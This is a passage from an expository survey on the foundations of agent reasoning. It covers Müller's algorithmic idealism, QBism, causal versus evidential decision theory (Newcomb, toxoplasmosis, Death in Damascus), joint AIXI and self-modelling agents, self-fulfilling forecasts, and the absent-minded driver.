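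People don't have preferences like these, since we can easily imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. Kosoy concedes that this is the strongest objection to the theory, and that every solution she knows of requires accepting something philosophically strange. One suggestion was that humans aren't perfect physicalists. Another was that an agent can never be certain that death is final, so its apparent preference for death might reflect a belief about what comes afterwards. The second seems strained, because people can prefer death to torture while being quite sure that nothing comes afterwards.

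Ogren changes the transform instead. The new version starts only from possibilities in which the universe computes as little as the joint belief allows. In the lamp example, the probability that the program runs is now 0.7 rather than anything from 0.7 to 1. The agent that wants to prevent the simulated pain has an expected loss of 70, which it can reduce to 0 by disconnecting the lamp. Ogren proves that the new transform always produces a consistent belief about which computations the universe runs, and that applying it again to that belief changes nothing.

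Kosoy and Appel considered a similar change in 2021. Under the original transform, a more detailed description of the same universe can only narrow the agent's beliefs about which computations the universe runs. They thought the change would break this property and probably make the agent worse at learning. But some change seems unavoidable for an agent with anything like human values, because the original theory can't represent the wish to prevent a computation.

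### Starting from the observer

Müller instead starts with the observer's state and lets Solomonoff's probabilities determine what comes next, so there is no world to which we have to connect the observations. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), he defends an updated version of this theory, *Algorithmic Idealism*, against the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes that reality consists of an external physical world. They describe the paper as an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find exactly where they disagree.

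Müller now calls the observer's state a *self state*. It is an abstract pattern, and everything about you at a given moment, including what there is to say about your past and future, depends only on it. In the simplest version, it is a string of binary digits *x*, which grows by one digit at a time, so that

chance that the next digit is b = P(xb) / P(x),

where P is a version of Solomonoff's probability. As before, he means these as real chances.

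His result, that an external world appears in the long run, favours simple worlds. Suppose a computer could simulate a world, and a rule locates one growing string of digits in it, such as the record in your brain. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the chances for that string. With probability at least 2^(−K), the theory's chances converge to those in that world.

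The rule that locates the string still acts as a bridge. If the program works by simulating the world, K has to cover both the world and the rule, just as Cai had to count the bits for both physics and bridge. The towel example also seems to take on a new meaning. For a Cartesian agent, the hypothesis that physics changes when everything goes black was an unreasonable belief. If the same weights are real chances, someone whose senses all went dark for the first time would have a small but real chance of finding that the world had changed. The size of that chance depends on the choice of programming language, and McQueen and Müller count as predictions only results that don't depend on that choice.

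Müller's theory also needs a proof that people will agree about what happens. Suppose you are almost certain that you will see your friend watch the sun rise tomorrow. In an ordinary physical theory, it follows that she will almost certainly see it. In Müller's theory, the probability that she will see it depends on her own self state, while the probability that you will see her watch it depends on the world that explains your self state. He proves that these probabilities match in the long run, and that they are close if her state contains much more information than the program that describes her behaviour in your world. He argues that this condition holds for the people we normally meet. If the probabilities did not match, she would be what he calls a *probabilistic zombie*, whose future as you see it differs from the future she experiences.

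Müller thinks the theory is useful where physics gives no guidance. Suppose someone scans you while you sleep and starts many simulations, each of a slightly different version of you. Should you expect to wake up in one of them, and if so, in which? A physicist can list all the copies without answering this. Adlam would conclude that nothing fixes the answer. Müller instead adds a law to fix it, under which the futures that best continue the pattern of your present state are more likely.

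He treats Boltzmann brains in the same way. On his view, your self state is a pattern that ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains share, and asking which of them you are is like asking whether the number five is the fingers on your left hand or those on your right. You can still ask what you will experience next. An ordinary day continues the pattern of your memories and sudden disintegration doesn't, so the ordinary day is far more likely, however many Boltzmann brains there are. If so, cosmologists would have no reason to reject a theory for predicting too many Boltzmann brains.

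### What the probabilities are about

McQueen's first objection is that Müller hasn't explained what his probabilities are probabilities of. If you have a chance of moving from one self state to another, there should be a "you" that moves. But if selves exist in addition to the states and jump between them, a relative you are talking to could jump into the state of a disintegrating Boltzmann brain. You would go on talking to someone, but it isn't clear who. And if surgeons separated the two halves of a patient's brain and each half lived on in its own body, the patient's self would have to jump into one body and leave the other without a self, and nobody could tell which body it was in.

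Alternatively, a self might be just a series of connected states. Derek Parfit defended a view of this kind, but McQueen argues that it depends on a physical world, in which the states of one person's life are continuous in space and time. Müller's self states are abstract patterns with no location. Psychological continuity doesn't help either, because every possible continuation of your present state exists as a pattern. In one you read the next sentence, in another you reread this one, and in a third you throw the paper away. If a self always followed the most probable continuation, nothing improbable could ever happen to anyone.

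Müller replies that he doesn't need selves. He takes the question "what will happen to me next?" as basic, and compares this to how physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean. Suppose someone duplicates Alice, then duplicates both copies, and so on. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 people who remember being Alice. All of them are conscious, and there is no fact in the world about which one she "really" became. Müller still holds that Alice had a particular chance of becoming each of them. Some of them will have seen such improbable things that they reject his theory, but he says you are very unlikely to end up in their position.

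This last answer seems to assume what McQueen was asking about. All 1,024 people exist, and each will say that she was Alice, so it is hard to see how "you" could be unlikely to be one of them unless there is some further fact about which one you become. The comparison with quantum theory also gives only limited support, because physicists can repeat a quantum experiment thousands of times and compare results, whereas Müller's chances are often private to one observer. McQueen and Müller acknowledge this difference, and Müller agrees that the interpretation of his probabilities needs more work.

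The second objection concerns Boltzmann brains. A self state has to contain more than conscious experience, or there would be no reason to expect a person in dreamless sleep to wake up. In one of Müller's own examples, an insect is walking towards the edge of a table, and its nervous system contains signs of the edge that it hasn't noticed. If unnoticed signs are part of the self state, a Boltzmann brain's self state might contain signs of the chaos around it, perhaps in the outer layers of the cortex. The brain's disintegration would then be predictable and, by Müller's rule, likely. Leaving those signs out of the self state looks like an arbitrary way to save the result.

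Müller answers that nearly all Boltzmann brains contain no such signs. A brain that forms by chance most often does so in surroundings unrelated to it, so neither the conscious nor the unconscious part of its state carries information about what is outside or helps to predict the chaos that follows. Each particular chaotic future is therefore very improbable. There are so many of these futures that their total probability could still be large, but it stays small because a program that produces an orderly life followed by noise has to specify when the noise begins. Picking out one moment in a billion takes about 30 bits, which reduces the program's weight by a factor of about a billion.

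This is a good answer to the claim that counting Boltzmann brains shows we are probably about to disintegrate. But it doesn't tell a person what to expect, because she knows only part of her own self state. If the unconscious part contained signs of trouble, her real chances could differ a lot from her best guess. Müller accepts that he had not dealt with this problem before, and it remains open how someone should form credences from partial knowledge of her own state. He rejects the charge that his theory predicts a boring life, since simple laws can have very surprising results, and people are often surprised in a world that obeys ordinary physics.

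### QBism

QBism, which Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack developed in papers such as *Quantum-Bayesian Coherence* (2013), also starts from the agent, but QBists don't try to derive the world from what the agent observes. Unlike Müller's probabilities, which are chances, a QBist's are the credences of someone who is deciding what to do. For a QBist, the quantum state that a physicist assigns to an atom expresses her own credences about what she will experience if she acts on it, such as by sending it through a magnet. She uses the Born rule, which physicists use to calculate probabilities from quantum states, to work out how her credences about different possible measurements should fit together, much as she uses the ordinary rules of probability to work out that her credences in heads and tails should add up to 1. Suppose a friend measures the atom in a closed laboratory. He becomes certain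 of the result, while she, outside, still gives several results a positive credence. Neither has made a mistake, because each person's credences are about their own experiences. QBists believe that there is a world beyond the agent, but critics complain that they say too little about what it is like.

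## Represent the effect of the agent's own actions

A QBist's credences are about what she will experience if she acts in a certain way. Anyone making a decision needs credences of this kind, and even a complete set of probabilities for what happens does not determine them.

Suppose the caretaker keeps a log of a valve on his boiler. Over many mornings, he finds these proportions.

| | Fault | No fault |
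|---|---|---|
| Valve open | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Valve closed | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On mornings when the valve is open, the probability of a fault is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. He can't infer from this what will happen if he opens the valve today. If an open valve causes the fault, opening it raises the probability of a fault to 0.8. If the fault comes first and a safety device responds by opening the valve, opening it by hand leaves the probability at 0.5. Both accounts fit the log perfectly and would fit a longer one just as well.

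He could learn more from an experiment. Suppose he gives each account a credence of 1/2, disconnects the safety device and tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to open the valve. If the result is to open it, his credence in a fault is the average of 0.8 and 0.5, which is 0.65. If a fault follows, his credence that the valve causes faults rises to 0.4/0.65, or about 0.62. He uses a coin so that a fault can't influence whether the valve is open.

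### Three ways to represent an act

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage treated an act as a function that assigns an outcome to each state of the world. The agent has credences in the states but none in her own acts, and

value of an act = sum over states of (credence in the state × utility of the act's outcome in that state).

This works only if the states don't depend on the act. Suppose the caretaker can mend the furnace for 10 to avoid a loss of 50 from burst pipes, and he uses "the pipes burst" and "the pipes don't burst" as his states. If the pipes burst, he loses 60 if he mended the furnace and 50 if he didn't. If they don't burst, he loses 10 if he mended it and nothing if he didn't. Mending is worse by 10 in both states, so he would never mend the furnace. This reasoning is wrong because mending affects which state comes about.

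To avoid this, a state has to specify what would happen under each act. The valve then needs four states.

| State | Credence if the valve causes the fault | Credence if the fault opens the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Fault whatever he does | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fault only if he opens the valve | 0.6 | 0 |
| Fault only if he keeps it closed | 0 | 0 |
| No fault whatever he does | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Adding the first two rows gives the probability of a fault if he opens the valve, which is 0.8 in one column and 0.5 in the other. His decision depends only on the probability of a fault under each act, so the first column could equally be 0.16, 0.64, 0.04 and 0.16, which give the same probabilities. No experiment can distinguish the two sets of figures, because he can't both open the valve and keep it closed on the same morning.

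Savage's formula gives the right answer once the modeller has put the causal assumptions into the states. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the formula doesn't give a way to find the probability of each outcome under each act when something hidden influences both the act and the outcome. Savage also counts every function from states to outcomes as an act, including ones nobody could carry out, such as an act that produces a working boiler in every state. He needs these acts to derive the agent's credences from her preferences.

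Richard Jeffrey treated acts as propositions. "I open the valve" then has a credence just as "the building is cold" does, and

value of an act = sum over outcomes of (credence in the outcome given the act × utility of the outcome).

The states no longer have to be independent of the act. With "the pipes burst" and "the pipes don't burst" as outcomes, the formula gives expected losses of 10 for mending the furnace and 34.6 for doing nothing, the same as in the example of the taped gauge, so the caretaker should mend the furnace. But for the valve, the formula uses 0.8 whichever causal account is true, unless he includes further evidence that distinguishes his own opening of the valve from the openings in the log.

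A *causal model* makes the difference explicit. The modeller draws an arrow from each cause to its direct effects and gives each variable a probability that depends only on its direct causes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the joint probability of all the variables. To represent an intervention, which Judea Pearl writes as *do*(act), the modeller deletes the arrows into the act and fixes its value. If the arrow runs from the fault to the valve, the intervention deletes it and the fault keeps its original probability of 0.5. If the arrow runs from the valve to the fault, it stays in place and the fault has probability 0.8.

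### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists disagree about which of these probabilities an agent should use to choose. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the act that is the best news, by expected value conditional on the act, as in Jeffrey's formula. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the act whose effects the agent expects to be best. Everitt and colleagues compare them by including a hidden state that may influence both the act and the outcome, but that the act can't influence. The probability of an outcome is then

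EDT: sum over hidden states of (credence in the state *given the act* × chance of the outcome given the state and the act)

CDT: sum over hidden states of (credence in the state × chance of the outcome given the state and the act).

William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which causal and evidential decision theory disagree, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent may take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that she would take both.

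Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever option she chooses, and that before she decides, her credence that the opaque box is full is 1/2.

| Choice | Expected winnings by EDT | Expected winnings by CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Only the opaque box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

EDT recommends taking one box because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the larger prize. CDT recommends taking both because the contents are already fixed, so the second box gains her $1,000 whatever her credence is. With these prizes, EDT recommends one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Everitt and colleagues suggest that similar situations are therefore common, for example when employers predict whether an employee will be trustworthy. In a 2009 survey they cite, 31.4% of 931 philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 21.3% favoured taking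 one.

EDT looks worse in the *toxoplasmosis problem*. A parasite makes people fond of cats and also makes them ill, and the agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. We can reuse the caretaker's table, with the parasite as the fault and petting as the open valve, so 80% of people who pet kittens have the parasite, as do 20% of those who don't. Suppose petting has a value of 1 and having the parasite a value of −10. Under EDT, the expected value is 1 − 8 = −7 for petting and −2 for not petting, so she should refuse. CDT uses a 50% chance of having the parasite in both cases, which gives 1 − 5 = −4 for petting and −5 for not petting, so she should pet the kitten. Refusing seems pointless, because petting doesn't give anyone the parasite.

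A defender of EDT can reply that the agent has more evidence than this. If the parasite works by making people feel drawn to cats, and she can tell how drawn she feels, her credence that she has it should already reflect that feeling. Petting the kitten would give her no further evidence that she has it, and EDT would agree with CDT. This reply, the *tickle defence*, fails if the parasite can influence her choice without producing any feeling she could notice.

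Everitt and colleagues judge a decision theory by whether its followers get the most utility. They conclude that CDT fails Newcomb's problem, EDT fails the toxoplasmosis problem, and neither theory is the final answer. But this standard is less neutral than it seems. People who take one box end up richer on average than people who take both, and people who don't pet kittens also end up better off on average, because fewer of them have the parasite. To conclude that one-boxing and petting get the most utility, we have to compare averages in Newcomb's problem and effects in the toxoplasmosis problem. One could defend this by arguing that the predictor responds to how the agent makes decisions and the parasite doesn't, but that defence needs a further theory. A causal decision theorist will say that the one-boxers are rich because the predictor rewarded them in advance, and that each of them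 could still have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

### Can an agent predict the choice it is making?

In Newcomb's problem, CDT gives the same advice whatever the agent's credence that the box is full. In other cases, its advice depends on how likely she thinks each of her own acts is. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed a man who knows that Death will wait for him tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, having predicted which city he will be in. Suppose Death predicts correctly 90% of the time, and let *c* be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be there is

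0.9c + 0.1(1 − c) = 0.1 + 0.8c.

If *c* is 0.9, this is 0.82, so under CDT he should stay in Damascus. As he comes to accept this conclusion, *c* falls, and once it is below 1/2, CDT implies that he should leave. He has a reason to change his mind unless *c* is exactly 1/2.

Some philosophers, including Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, deny that the agent can have a credence like *c* while he is still deciding. Rabinowicz's *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* summarises two of their arguments. One is that if a credence is a willingness to bet at certain odds, a deliberating agent has no such credence about which option he will choose, because he can choose the option that wins the bet.

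For example, suppose staying at home is worth 5 more to me than going to the cinema. Someone offers me a bet that costs 40 and pays 50 if I go. I would gain 10, which is more than 5, so I accept and go. If the bet had cost 4 and paid 5, I would have gained only 1, so I would have refused and stayed at home. Both bets are worth taking for anyone whose credence that I will go is above 0.8, but I accept only the first. My choice depends on the size of the gain, so it doesn't reveal a credence.

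The other argument is that credences in one's own options would be useless, because an agent who knows what each option would lead to has everything she needs to choose. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi adds that he and Spohn consider such credences useless in deliberation, but contradictory only if one makes further assumptions.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the thesis. He answers arguments for it from agency, betting and decision theory, among others, and proposes many uses for credences in one's own options. The betting argument does seem weak, because it shows only that bets are a poor way to measure these credences. A large bet on whether I will sleep well tonight might keep me awake, but I can still have an opinion about how well I will sleep. Whether the argument from uselessness succeeds depends on the decision theory. The man in Damascus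 needs *c* if he follows CDT, although Levi would count this against CDT.

The disagreement may be partly about what the thesis is. Katia Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, describes it as the idea that it isn't rational to consider predictions of your own choice while you deliberate, whereas Hájek understands it as a claim about having the credences at all. You could be 95% confident that you'll keep a promise and still think it wrong to treat that confidence as a reason when deciding whether to keep it. Liu and Price, in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, argue that such disputes are often about terminology. If we define credences by betting behaviour, as Frank Ramsey did, the thesis holds, but a trivial extension of his model makes it false. They find that James Joyce, a critic of the thesis, accepts effectively the same idea in different words.

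A modeller can leave these credences out if the decision rule doesn't use them. But EDT uses the credence in an outcome given an action, which is undefined if the action has a credence of 0. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every available action a positive probability, including actions the agent will never choose.

### Actions as inputs or as things to predict

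The same choice arises for agents that predict whole observation histories. AIXI, the agent from the delusion box study, treats its actions as inputs. Its programs predict only *percepts* (each an observation and a reward), so an unexpected action never counts against a program. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who can affect the game by pressing buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating her.

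We could instead use one predictor for the whole sequence, including the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about a lamp and a button that isn't connected to it. On the first, the agent presses the button with probability 0.9 and the lamp lights afterwards. On the second, the agent presses it with probability 0.1 and the lamp stays dark. Now the agent presses the button. If the model treats the press as an input, the hypotheses remain equally likely, so the model predicts that the lamp will light with probability 0.5. If the model predicts actions too, the press is evidence for the first hypothesis, and the probability rises to 0.9.

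Everitt and colleagues extend EDT and CDT to agents that act many times. All their agents treat past actions as evidence about the hidden state, but a causal agent doesn't treat the actions she is still considering as evidence about it. An *action-evidential* agent conditions on the next action, and a *policy-evidential* agent conditions on a complete policy, a rule for what to do after each possible history. There is no separate policy-causal version, because intervening on later actions adds no evidence about the hidden state and has no effect on the next percept.

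| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, one box | Doesn't sign, one box | Signs, one box |
| Newcomb with a chance to look | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't look, one box | Doesn't care about looking, both boxes |
| Toxoplasmosis | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| Toxoplasmosis with a doctor | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet | Doesn't see the doctor, doesn't pet | Sees the doctor, pets |

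The contract costs $300,000 and obliges the agent to pay $2,000 if she takes both boxes. Evidential agents expect to take one box anyway, so they don't need it. A causal agent knows she would take both without it. If she can sign before the predictor makes its prediction, the contract will make her take one box and the predictor will almost certainly fill it, leaving her with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. She has no reason to sign after the prediction.

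Evidential agents prefer not to look inside the opaque box before choosing, even if they can. Once they had seen what was in it, taking both boxes would no longer be evidence that it was empty, so they would take both. They can foresee this, and so can the predictor. Critics of EDT often complain about this odd recommendation to avoid free information.

In the last problem, the agent can pay a doctor to remove the parasite before she knows whether she will meet a kitten. Suppose she has the parasite with probability 1/2 and will meet a kitten with probability 1/2, and her model gives her an 80% chance of petting it if she has the parasite and a 20% chance if she doesn't. A policy-evidential agent who plans to leave any kitten alone conditions on acting consistently with that plan. The probability that she does so is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 if she has the parasite and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 if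 she doesn't, so her credence that she has the parasite falls from 0.5 to 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. The doctor may then no longer seem worth the fee. An action-evidential agent won't update on her refusal until a kitten appears, so she goes to the doctor.

Everitt and colleagues have a policy-evidential agent consider only policies that it would still follow when the time came. Without this restriction, the agent might seem able to make rain unlikely by planning to do something very out of character if it rains. The restriction usually excludes such a plan, because the out-of-character action would usually not be the best one if it did rain.

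They also show that CDT depends on how the modeller divides up the uncertainty. If we replace all the hidden states with a single one and leave the rest to chance, without changing the probability of any history, neither evidential agent changes her choices. But the causal agent now makes the same choices as the action-evidential agent, because there is no longer a hidden state for her actions to be evidence about. A purely observational model therefore doesn't determine what a causal agent should do. The caretaker gets 0.8 from his log, and he needs an assumption about what produced the data in it to replace that with 0.5. Everitt and colleagues say there is no general principle yet for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

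### When the predictor can't learn a simple rule

Wyeth and Hutter study *joint AIXI*, which applies Solomonoff's method to the combined sequence of actions and percepts and then plans as well as it can. It is a kind of action-evidential agent because it gives more weight, as theories of its environment, to programs that predicted its own actions well. Researchers had usually assumed this design would fail, but nobody appears to have analysed it in detail before.

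Wyeth and Hutter consider a very simple environment in which the actions and percepts are 0s and 1s and every percept copies the action just before it. AIXI predicts these percepts well because one of its programs prints whatever it reads, and that program's weight puts a lower limit on the probability of the correct percepts. But they show that for some infinite sequences of actions, the joint predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will be a copy. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of copied percepts, given the actions, shrinks to zero.

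Solomonoff's probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1, because some programs print a few digits and then run for ever without printing another. For example, if the predictor gives the correct percept 0.6 and the incorrect one 0.001, the missing 0.399 is the probability that no further percept comes. *Normalizing* means dividing each probability by their total, which raises the correct one to 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized predictor learns any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, however the agent acts. They doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

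The theorem shows that having a model predict the agent's actions can damage the model's predictions about everything else. But this result requires a sequence of actions that no computer could produce, as if an adversary had picked them to confuse the predictor. Joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence, so we don't know whether it would learn to behave well in ordinary environments.

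### Agents with a model of themselves

The adversarial case is a worry because joint AIXI doesn't fit any of its own hypotheses: no program in its mixture can compute its planning. It therefore can't expect to learn its own behaviour as it would learn an ordinary pattern. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents without this defect. Each of their hypotheses is a *universe*, which covers both the agent's behaviour and its surroundings. By averaging over universes, the agent obtains a *self-model*, which predicts its next action, and an environment model, which predicts the next percept given that action. It then chooses in the action-evidential way. Meulemans and colleagues prefer this to CDT partly because it allows new kinds of cooperation, and partly because present AI models estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily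 represent interventions.

Their main results assume a *grain of truth*, which means that the agent gives positive weight to the actual universe, itself included. The agent's predictions of its percepts and of its own actions then converge on the true probabilities. The condition is hard to satisfy because the agent's behaviour depends on its starting weights. Adding a hypothesis that correctly describes this behaviour changes the weights, which may change the behaviour and make the hypothesis wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that some predictors do include a correct hypothesis about the behaviour they produce.

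They also identify when a self-model makes a difference. Suppose the starting weights treat the agent's policy and its environment as independent, so that each universe's weight is its policy's weight multiplied by its environment's weight. An agent that plans optimally then behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent that treats its actions as inputs. Its own actions are evidence about the world only if it thinks its policy has something in common with the world. That belief is reasonable if the world contains copies of the same AI model, animals that share genes, or agents that have independently found the same solution to a problem. Simple universes also tend to have this feature, because two identical agents take less space to describe than two different ones.

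The *twin prisoner's dilemma* shows the effect. Two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose an agent has credence *a* that the other is an exact copy that will do the same as it does. Otherwise, the other agent chooses independently and cooperates with probability *x*. The expected payoffs are

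cooperate: 2a + 2(1 − a)x

defect: 1 + 2(1 − a)x.

So an evidential agent cooperates if *a* is more than 1/2, whatever *x* is. A causal agent defects even if *a* is 1, because its choice can't affect what the copy does.

Meulemans and colleagues let two such evidential agents play repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. The agents are copies but don't know it. Suppose each starts with a credence of 0.2 that the other is a copy, so both defect. Matching choices are evidence that they are copies, and this evidence is stronger the less likely an independent opponent would be to make the same choices. If an independent opponent would defect in the first round with probability 0.5, in both of the first two with probability 0.3, and in all of the first three with probability 0.2, then the agents' credence rises to 0.33 after the first round, 0.45 after the second and 0.56 after the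 third. It has then passed 1/2, so they cooperate from the fourth round on. If they had thought that at least a quarter of independent opponents would defect for ever, their credence would never have passed 1/2, and they would have kept defecting.

Both outcomes are *subjective embedded equilibria*, in which each agent's policy is best by its own beliefs and those beliefs are accurate about what actually happens, though not necessarily about what would have happened otherwise. In games like this, where everyone can see all the actions, Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium, given a grain of truth. Once the agents have settled on cooperating, neither finds out what the other would have done if it had itself defected, but their reason for cooperating depends on a belief about that. Someone who thinks the agents should use CDT will say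 that they shouldn't base their choice on this belief, and playing more rounds won't show which side is wrong.

### Facts that depend on what the agent believes

An agent's beliefs can also affect the world before it chooses any action. Suppose a respected forecaster announces her credence *c* that there will be a run on a bank. The announcement makes depositors nervous, so the probability of a run is

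0.2 + 0.6c.

If she announces 0.2, the probability is 0.32, and if she announces 0.8, it is 0.68. Her announcement matches the probability it produces only if *c* = 0.2 + 0.6*c*, which gives *c* = 0.5. She could not have found this number from the bank's accounts without also considering the effect of her forecast.

Other cases have several stable credences or none. If depositors run with probability 0.9 when she announces at least 0.5 and with probability 0.1 otherwise, then 0.1 and 0.9 are both stable. If regulators step in whenever she announces at least 0.5, the probability of a run might instead be 0.1 when she announces at least 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise, so every announcement would be wrong.

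Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of artificial agents, argues that the usual reasons for having Bayesian credences don't apply to facts like these. He distinguishes facts that affect the agent's reasoning or observations, which it already knows, from facts that depend on its reasoning, which it partly controls. He thinks Bayesian probability is for the remaining facts, which do neither. A standard argument for Bayesian credences is that if yours break the rules of probability, some other credences would be more accurate however the world turned out. This assumes that your credences don't affect how the world turns out.

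Critics object that we need probabilities for the past too, since detectives and historians have to reason about past events they are uncertain of. Garrabrant partly answers this by using "past" to mean only what has reached the agent, but he conceded that we can't always separate the part of a fact that someone has observed from the part they haven't. Another objection is that most future events don't depend on anyone's beliefs. For example, the Sun will expand on the same date whatever anyone thinks about it. Garrabrant allows Bayesian reasoning about many future events, such as our own future observations, because they depend partly on things we don't influence.

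A more serious objection is that not every argument for probability relies on accuracy. Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from conditions on how to extend logic to uncertain claims, and those conditions don't involve time or the effects of belief. One can also include the believer in the model. The forecaster can treat her announcement as an act, separate from her private credence. After announcing 0.2, she can then privately believe that a run has probability 0.32 without circularity. This works well for announcements, but not when the private credence itself affects the outcome, as when someone's confidence that she will get through a speech steadies her voice. She can still calculate what each level of confidence would lead to, but when several levels are stable, Cox's theorem doesn't determine which one she should have.

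An unstable credence can even be more accurate than a stable one. If the forecaster announces a credence of c, her expected squared error, given the run's actual probability, is 0.2 + 0.2c − 0.2c². This error is highest, at 0.25, when she announces the stable value of 0.5, and falls to 0.2 when she announces 0 or 1. Announcing either extreme makes it easier to predict whether the run will happen, although the announcement no longer matches the run's probability.

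Hilary Greaves, in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), gave an example in which maximising accuracy seems to require an absurd belief. Emily can plainly see a child in front of her. Ten other children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − q/2, where *q* is her credence that the first child is there. If *q* is 1, each of the ten comes out with probability 1/2, so her best credence in each coming out is 1/2, for a total expected error of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5. If she convinces herself that there is no child in front of her, all ten are certain to come out. She can then be certain that they will, and her total error is 1, for the child she can see. Greaves considered versions of evidential and causal decision theory for choosing beliefs. A variant of the causal one handled most of her cases well, but none gave the intuitive answer in cases like Emily's. Greaves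 took this as support for the view that rational belief does not consist in bringing about the most accurate beliefs overall.

In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie used a similar conflict to challenge the rules of probability. Suppose a claim P is true if and only if your credence in P is less than 1/2. If you obey the rules, your credences in P and not-P add up to 1. Your total squared error is then lowest when you give each 1/2, which makes P false and the error 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If you keep your credence in P at 1/2 but raise your credence in not-P to 1, your credences add up to 1.5, which breaks the rules, but P is still false and the error falls to 0.25.

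Caie concluded that the goal of accuracy doesn't always support obeying the rules of probability. One could respond, as with Emily, that the calculation shouldn't let a person score well by choosing credences for their effect on what is true. But then accuracy can't be the whole reason for obeying the rules in ordinary cases either, and anyone defending them needs a reason that still applies when the truth depends on what a person believes.

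## Choose an action when the same decision is faced more than once

If Sleeping Beauty is offered the same bet on the coin every time she wakes, she can't tell whether this is her only chance to take it or one of two. She could decide afresh at each waking, using her credences about what day it is. Or she could work out which policy for the whole experiment was best *ex ante*, meaning before it began, and follow that. Whether these methods lead to the same choice depends on how she divides her credence and on whether she follows causal or evidential decision theory (CDT or EDT).

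### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, he has to leave the motorway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he will spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and at each one he won't remember whether he has already passed one, so he can't plan to do one thing at the first exit and another at the second.

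If he has to choose between always exiting and always continuing, he should continue, which gets him 1 instead of 0. But he can do better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so

ex ante value = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, and the trip is then worth 4/3.

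Now he comes to a junction. Under this policy, he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so his credence that this is the first should be 1/(1 + 2/3), or 3/5. Suppose he reconsiders, and assumes that whatever probability he picks now will apply here and at any later junction. If this is the first junction, a new *p* is worth 4p − 3p², as before. If it is the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. His expected payoff is

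(3/5)(4p − 3p²) + (2/5)(4 − 3p),

which is 1.6 if he keeps *p* at 2/3 but rises to 1.8 if he lowers it to 1/3. So he seems to have a reason to change his plan, although he knew he would reach a junction and his preferences are the same as they were in the bar. If he always drove this way, his trips would be worth only 1 on average.

Aumann, Hart and Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the considerations at the two stages differ, but without any inconsistency. At a junction, the driver can decide only what to do there. He has to take his behaviour at the other junction as given. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, his options are worth

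exit now: (3/5 × 0) + (2/5 × 4) = 1.6

continue now: 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + (2/5 × 1) = 1.6.

Neither is better, so he has no reason to abandon his policy of choosing between them at random.

The calculation that favoured 1/3 assumes that if he is at the second junction, he followed the old policy at the first, although the same reasoning would have led him to change it there. If he allows for this, his credence in being at the first junction changes, and so does the best *p*. The only value he would then have no reason to revise is 4/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 when calculated before the drive.

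In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accept that this treatment is plausible but see no reason to consider it the only correct one. They ask why a driver who changes his mind now should think this is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also think the paradox is strongest when he cannot randomise, because whichever action he expects to take, he has a reason to take the other. If he expects to continue at both junctions, his credence in being at the first is 1/2, so exiting is worth 2 and continuing only 1. If he expects to exit, he must be at the first junction, so he should continue now and will get home by exiting at the next. This problem doesn't arise when he plans in the bar, since always continuing is better than always exiting.

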